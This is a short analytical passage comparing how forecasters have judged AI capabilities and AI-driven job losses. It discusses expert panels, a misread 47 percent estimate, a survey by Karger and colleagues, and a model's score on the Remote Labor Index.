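There is fairly good evidence that forecasters have underestimated what AI would be able to do, at least on expert panels in recent years. The evidence that they overestimate job losses is much weaker, because the famous 47 percent was a misreading and the five years in Amodei's forecast are not over. The two kinds of forecast also come from different people. The capability forecasts are the medians of large panels, while the job forecasts that people remember are usually the most dramatic ones.

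A fair test would score the same people on both, which Karger and colleagues' survey will make possible in 2030. The economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance, which already looks too high. Fable 5.2 has completed 41 percent of the Remote Labor Index's projects, many of which take a freelancer more than a day. The comparison is loose because the index covers much more than software and the scenarios also include household robots, where progress may be slower. The economists' forecast that participation will barely change has not been tested in a comparable way.
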